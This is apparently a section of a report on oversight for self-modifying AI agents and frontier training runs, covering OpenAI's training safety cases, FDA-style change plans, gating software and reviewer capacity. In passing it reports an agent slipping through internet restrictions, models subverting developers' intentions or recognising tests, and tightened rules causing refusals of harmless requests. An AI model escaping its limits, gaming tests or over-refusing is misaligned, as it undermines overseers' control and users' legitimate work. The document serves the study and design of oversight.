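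In this report's terms, those are losses in truthfulness and authorised scope compared with the incumbent. In 2025, OpenAI had mostly used its deception tests to track progress rather than to block launches, so this changes what can stop a release. The quoted account gives no margin, so we can't tell whether the decision rested on a threshold fixed in advance or a judgement made at the time.

OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in future versions. That is sensible, but each newly trained model will be a new candidate and need fresh tests.

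Testing a finished model cannot prevent harm that occurs during training. In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. An agent that retrains its own weights raises the same problem, so someone should approve the training run as well as the resulting weights.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for that approval. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous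 as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
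3. Senior leaders review both. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

The dissent report would be the easiest part to copy in an approval process for self-modifying agents. With GPT-4o, the testers had vague doubts, but the numbers were favourable. Assigning one person to find flaws and requiring a written reply makes an objection harder to ignore.

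Letting each reviewer veto a run reduces the chance of approving a bad one, but by less than it might seem. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 40% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it $0.4^3 \approx 6\%$ of the time, but reviewers who read the same document will often miss the same thing. If each also wrongly vetoes one good run in ten, together they could stop up to 27% of good runs, even when their errors are independent.

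The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. They also call for tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that block a run if exceeded. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company.

### Approving a kind of change in advance

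Reviewing each change separately is slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an alternative for medical software that uses AI, the predetermined change control plan. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device has to apply again. Under such a plan, which Congress authorised in 2022, the FDA approves certain future changes together with the device. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

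- a description of the planned changes, specific enough to verify;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, tests with acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users; and
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

A change that follows the plan and passes its tests needs no new application. A change that fails the test criteria is not implemented, and a change outside the plan goes through the ordinary process.

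An agent's owner could write a similar plan. It might let the gate install changes of up to 200 words to the planning prompt, as long as the tools, memory and permissions stay the same and the candidate meets the usual margins on fresh tasks. A person would decide on all other changes. Such a plan is useful because people debate the tests before they have a tempting candidate to approve.

The comparison is limited because a change to an agent can affect more of its behaviour than a change to a medical device. A manufacturer can say that it will retrain a scan reader on images from a new scanner, and the device will still read scans, but two hundred words in an agent's prompt can affect anything it does. Limiting which files may change doesn't limit which behaviours may change, so the protected dimensions need testing even for changes the plan permits. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer,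 while most teams would be approving their own plans. A plan that runs for years also needs a fixed reference, or bio-creep can occur.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes Antahkarana, open software for running agents. The software can propose changes only to its own policy rules. A change that tightens the rules may take effect automatically, but one that loosens them always needs a person to merge it. Each proposal also includes a prediction of its effect, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction turns out wrong.

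Seven gates, each with tests fixed in advance, come before this loop. The check is especially strong for the rule that no action reaches the outside world without a token from the control layer. A program verified this rule in all of the roughly one million reachable states of a simplified model of the system, then checked records of actual runs. It also found a counterexample in a deliberately broken model, which is good evidence that it can detect a violation. But the result covers the software that coordinates the agent, not the language model, so it can't show that an action with a valid token is wise.

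Sorting changes by whether they tighten or loosen the rules lets reviewers spend their time on the riskier half. This works when a rule is a list of permitted actions, but less well when it is written in prose, because an instruction to plan thoroughly and see the task through is not obviously tighter or looser. Tighter rules can also do harm. SafeHarness, for instance, increased refusals but also lowered scores on harmless requests. A long series of automatic tightenings could leave an agent that is safe mainly because it does very little, so usefulness has to be a protected dimension here too.

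MOSS, a 2026 system that Cai and colleagues describe briefly, rewrites the source code of agent frameworks such as OpenClaw and tests each change against failures that occurred in use. It asks the user to approve every change before deploying it, and rolls back if the new version fails its health checks. Health checks are good at catching crashes but can miss the losses on previously solved tasks that concern Cai and colleagues, and a user who sees only the repaired failure can't know about those losses.

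### Whether people can keep up

An agent writes a change in minutes, but reviewing one properly can take hours. Suppose five candidates a day pass the offline tests and the reviewers can review four. After 40 working days, 40 candidates are waiting, and a new one will wait ten days, by which time it may be useless. If the reviewers approve even one change a day, the incumbent it was tested against will be ten versions old, and under Wu and colleagues' rule the team will have to rebuild and retest it. Reviewing five a day would stop the queue growing, but the backlog would stay at 40, and each approval would still put the other candidates out of date.

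The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims, such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions. That is six person-months per claim. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, OpenAI could go through several versions before a review this thorough finished, so such reviews can inform the rules for approval but can't be a step in every approval.

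Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses when nobody answers an alert. An approval gate should work the same way and keep the current version of the agent if no reviewer responds. Under the guidelines, AI agents also help clean up training data, which saves reviewers time but requires someone to check the agents.

More staff won't help if reviewers can't follow what they are reading. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI executives Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it could do far more than people can understand. They propose requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold.

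A team can test its reviewers by slipping known bad changes into the queue, with a block that prevents their installation, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 14 out of 20, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Repeating the test as the number of proposals grows would show whether the reviewers have started approving changes without reading them.
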